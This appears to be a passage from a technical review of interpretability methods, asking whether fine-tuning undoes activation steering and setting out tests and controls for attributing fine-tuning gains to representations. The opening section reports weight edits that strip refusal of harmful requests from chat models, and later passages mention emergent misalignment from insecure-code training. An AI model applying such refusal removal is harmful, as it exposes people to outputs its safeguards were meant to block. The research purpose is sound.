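*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* addresses the same question by editing the weights first and then fine-tuning them. The researchers edited five chat models to refuse fewer harmful requests, and separately to give shorter answers when asked to be brief. For refusal in the three Llama models, they used the weight edit equivalent to removing a direction from the residual stream. In the other cases, they weakened or amplified a direction. They then trained all the weights further on ordinary data, using either supervised learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

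| Average over five models | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised training and 2% under reinforcement learning. About 0.1% of the supervised examples contained refusals, which seems to have been enough to bring the behaviour back. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself caused the smaller loss.

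The researchers also gave the unedited models the same supervised training, and their refusal rate rose from 90% to 94%. In SOLAR, the edit still seems to have had some effect after training. The edited model went from 4% back to 62%, slightly above SOLAR's original 60%, but the same training raised the unedited model to 79%.

To see whether training had undone the edit, the researchers measured how strongly the edited matrices write along the steering direction d:

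restored fraction = (|dᵀW_trained| − |dᵀW_edited|) / (|dᵀW_original| − |dᵀW_edited|)

A value of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means that the original strength has returned. The average over all 20 runs was 0.004 (0.4%). For refusal after supervised training, the value was 0.010, although most of the behaviour had come back.

Training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along d as it did on average along 1,000 random directions, but what it added along d depended on different inputs. Suppose a matrix originally writes 10z₁ along d, where z₁ is one input, and the edit reduces this to zero. If training then adds 0.2z₂, where z₂ is a different input, the restored fraction is 0.2/10, or 2%, but none of the original dependence on z₁ has returned. In the three Llama models with full refusal removal, the new dependence on inputs had an average cosine of only 0.07 with the original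 one.

The correlation between the restored fraction of the edit and the recovery of behaviour was 0.23 (p = 0.32), with a wide 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.61. The small size of the restored fraction is better evidence against a direct effect, because it would be surprising if restoring 1% of an edit directly brought back 69% of the behaviour.

Refusal can therefore return without training undoing the edit, probably through another mechanism that the experiment doesn't identify. Refusal might depend on other directions, or the small new weights might still move activations along d when their inputs are large. In the partly edited models, stronger inputs could also pass through what remained of the original writing along d. The researchers expect that d no longer controls refusal after training, but they didn't test this. They could do so by removing d from the retrained model's activations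 as it runs. If refusals disappeared again, the model would still be using d.

Incidental features of the data can also affect how quickly a behaviour returns. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few examples of good behaviour seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

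### Crossing the weights with the representation

Adding a representation to the base model and removing it from the fine-tuned one answer different questions, so it is best to do both on the same test. This gives a two-by-two design, in which the weights come from either model and so does the value of the representation. For a subspace with projection matrix P, the two mixed conditions use the activations

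base weights: Ph_tuned + (I − P)h_base

fine-tuned weights: Ph_base + (I − P)h_tuned

Suppose the percentages of correct answers are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Base value of the representation | Fine-tuned value of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 40 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 70 | 80 |

The gain is 40 points. Adding the representation to the base model recovers (60 − 40)/40 = 50% of the gain, which measures sufficiency. Resetting it in the fine-tuned model loses (80 − 70)/40 = 25% of the gain, which measures necessity. Someone who ran only one test would credit the representation with half or a quarter of the gain, depending on the test.

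The difference between them is the interaction:

interaction = (80 − 70) − (60 − 40) = −10 points

Adding the representation to the base model raises the score by 20 points, but removing it from the fine-tuned model lowers the score by only 10. This suggests that the representation and the other changes from fine-tuning can each produce some of the same improvement. On a test of 100 questions, for example, fine-tuning might fix 10 questions through the representation alone, 20 through other changes alone, and 10 through either. Adding the representation to the base model would then fix 20 questions. Removing it from the fine-tuned model would break only 10, because the other changes would still fix the 10 that either can fix.

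A positive interaction means that the parts have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. If both mixed conditions scored 40, neither the representation nor the other changes would have any effect alone, and the interaction would be +40. If both scored 80, either would be enough for the full improvement, and the interaction would be −40. The German-answering LoRA that Loos and Eberle trained at a high learning rate was close to the second case.

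The interaction is a net figure, so different mixes of questions can produce the same value. If no intervention breaks an answer that the base model got right, the interaction equals the number of questions that need both parts minus the number that either part alone can fix. The invented scores are also consistent with 5 questions needing both parts, 15 needing either one, 5 needing only the representation and 15 needing only the other changes. Comparing the four conditions question by question distinguishes these mixes.

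Detecting an interaction of −10 points also requires a large test. With a separate sample of 100 questions in each condition, the interaction's standard error would be about 9 points. With 2,500 questions per condition, it would be just under 2, and using the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces it further. A ceiling on scores can also produce a negative interaction. If 20 out of 100 questions have faulty answer keys, no combination of changes can score above 80, so two independent improvements may look redundant.

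Haseeb and Tahir ran interventions in both directions but measured them differently. When they put the five heads' fine-tuned outputs into the base model, its activations moved along the misalignment direction 22% of the way toward the medical model's, 48% toward the finance model's and 52% toward the sports model's. These percentages are shares of a change in cosine similarity, but the removal results count misaligned answers, so the two can't be combined to calculate an interaction. Generating answers from the patched base model and counting the misaligned ones would supply the missing number.

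### The links in a full explanation

Even a complete two-by-two table doesn't show which weights produce the representation or how it affects the answer. Explaining a gain through a representation requires connecting the weight change to the representation and the representation to the behaviour. Each link needs its own test, with a control that could show that the test is misleading.

| Link | Test | Control |
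|---|---|---|
| The weight change produces the representation | Weight patching: copy the named weights into the base model and measure the representation | Copy weight changes of the same size from other components |
| Adding the representation yields the gain | Add it to the base model by a fixed rule | Random directions of equal norm, and an input-dependent adapter of equal size |
| Removing the representation loses the gain | Reset it to its base value in the fine-tuned model | Random changes of equal norm, and tests of unrelated abilities |
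| The downstream route is the same | Block the same later path in the steered and fine-tuned models | Block other paths, or substitute a representation of a different gain |
| Errors and side effects match | Compare individual answers on held-out inputs | A second fine-tuned model trained with a different random seed |

The test of the weights should also run in reverse, by restoring the named weights to their original values in the fine-tuned model. If this leaves the representation unchanged, other weights can produce it too.

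In the addition test, adding a vector of the same size in a random direction shows whether any disturbance of that size would help. The removal test needs a control matched in size too. If resetting the representation moves an activation by 20, the control should add a random vector of length 20. Deleting a random direction would be too small a change for a fair comparison, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 100 typically has a component of only about 1.6 along a random direction.

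An input-dependent adapter helps to show what a fixed vector is missing. In this model, one vector contains 4,096 numbers, while a rank-one adapter, which adds b(aᵀh), contains 8,192. To match these counts, a fair comparison would fit an adapter at one layer and fixed vectors at two, using the same fine-tuned outputs for both. If the adapter recovers much more of the gain, the amount added probably has to depend on the input. If they perform equally well, the test gives no reason to prefer the more complicated, input-dependent explanation.

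Testing the downstream route can distinguish two interventions that reach the same score in different ways, as blocking the text path did for the image generators. Blocking an essential path, such as all attention in a layer, proves little because any method would then fail. Replacing the signal on that path with one from a different gain is a more specific test.

The last link matters because two changes can produce the same average behaviour while affecting different inputs. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the base model's activation space. In four models trained on insecure code, answers became less harmful as this distance increased, with an average rank correlation of −0.75. When they instructed the original models to behave maliciously, the average correlation was only −0.08, so the instruction didn't generally reproduce the pattern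 from fine-tuning. The results varied widely between models, though, and for Olmo the two correlations were almost equal, at −0.65 and −0.66.

A steered model should pass the same kind of comparison on inputs near the training data and far from it. It should agree with the fine-tuned model as often as two fine-tuning runs on the same data agree with each other.
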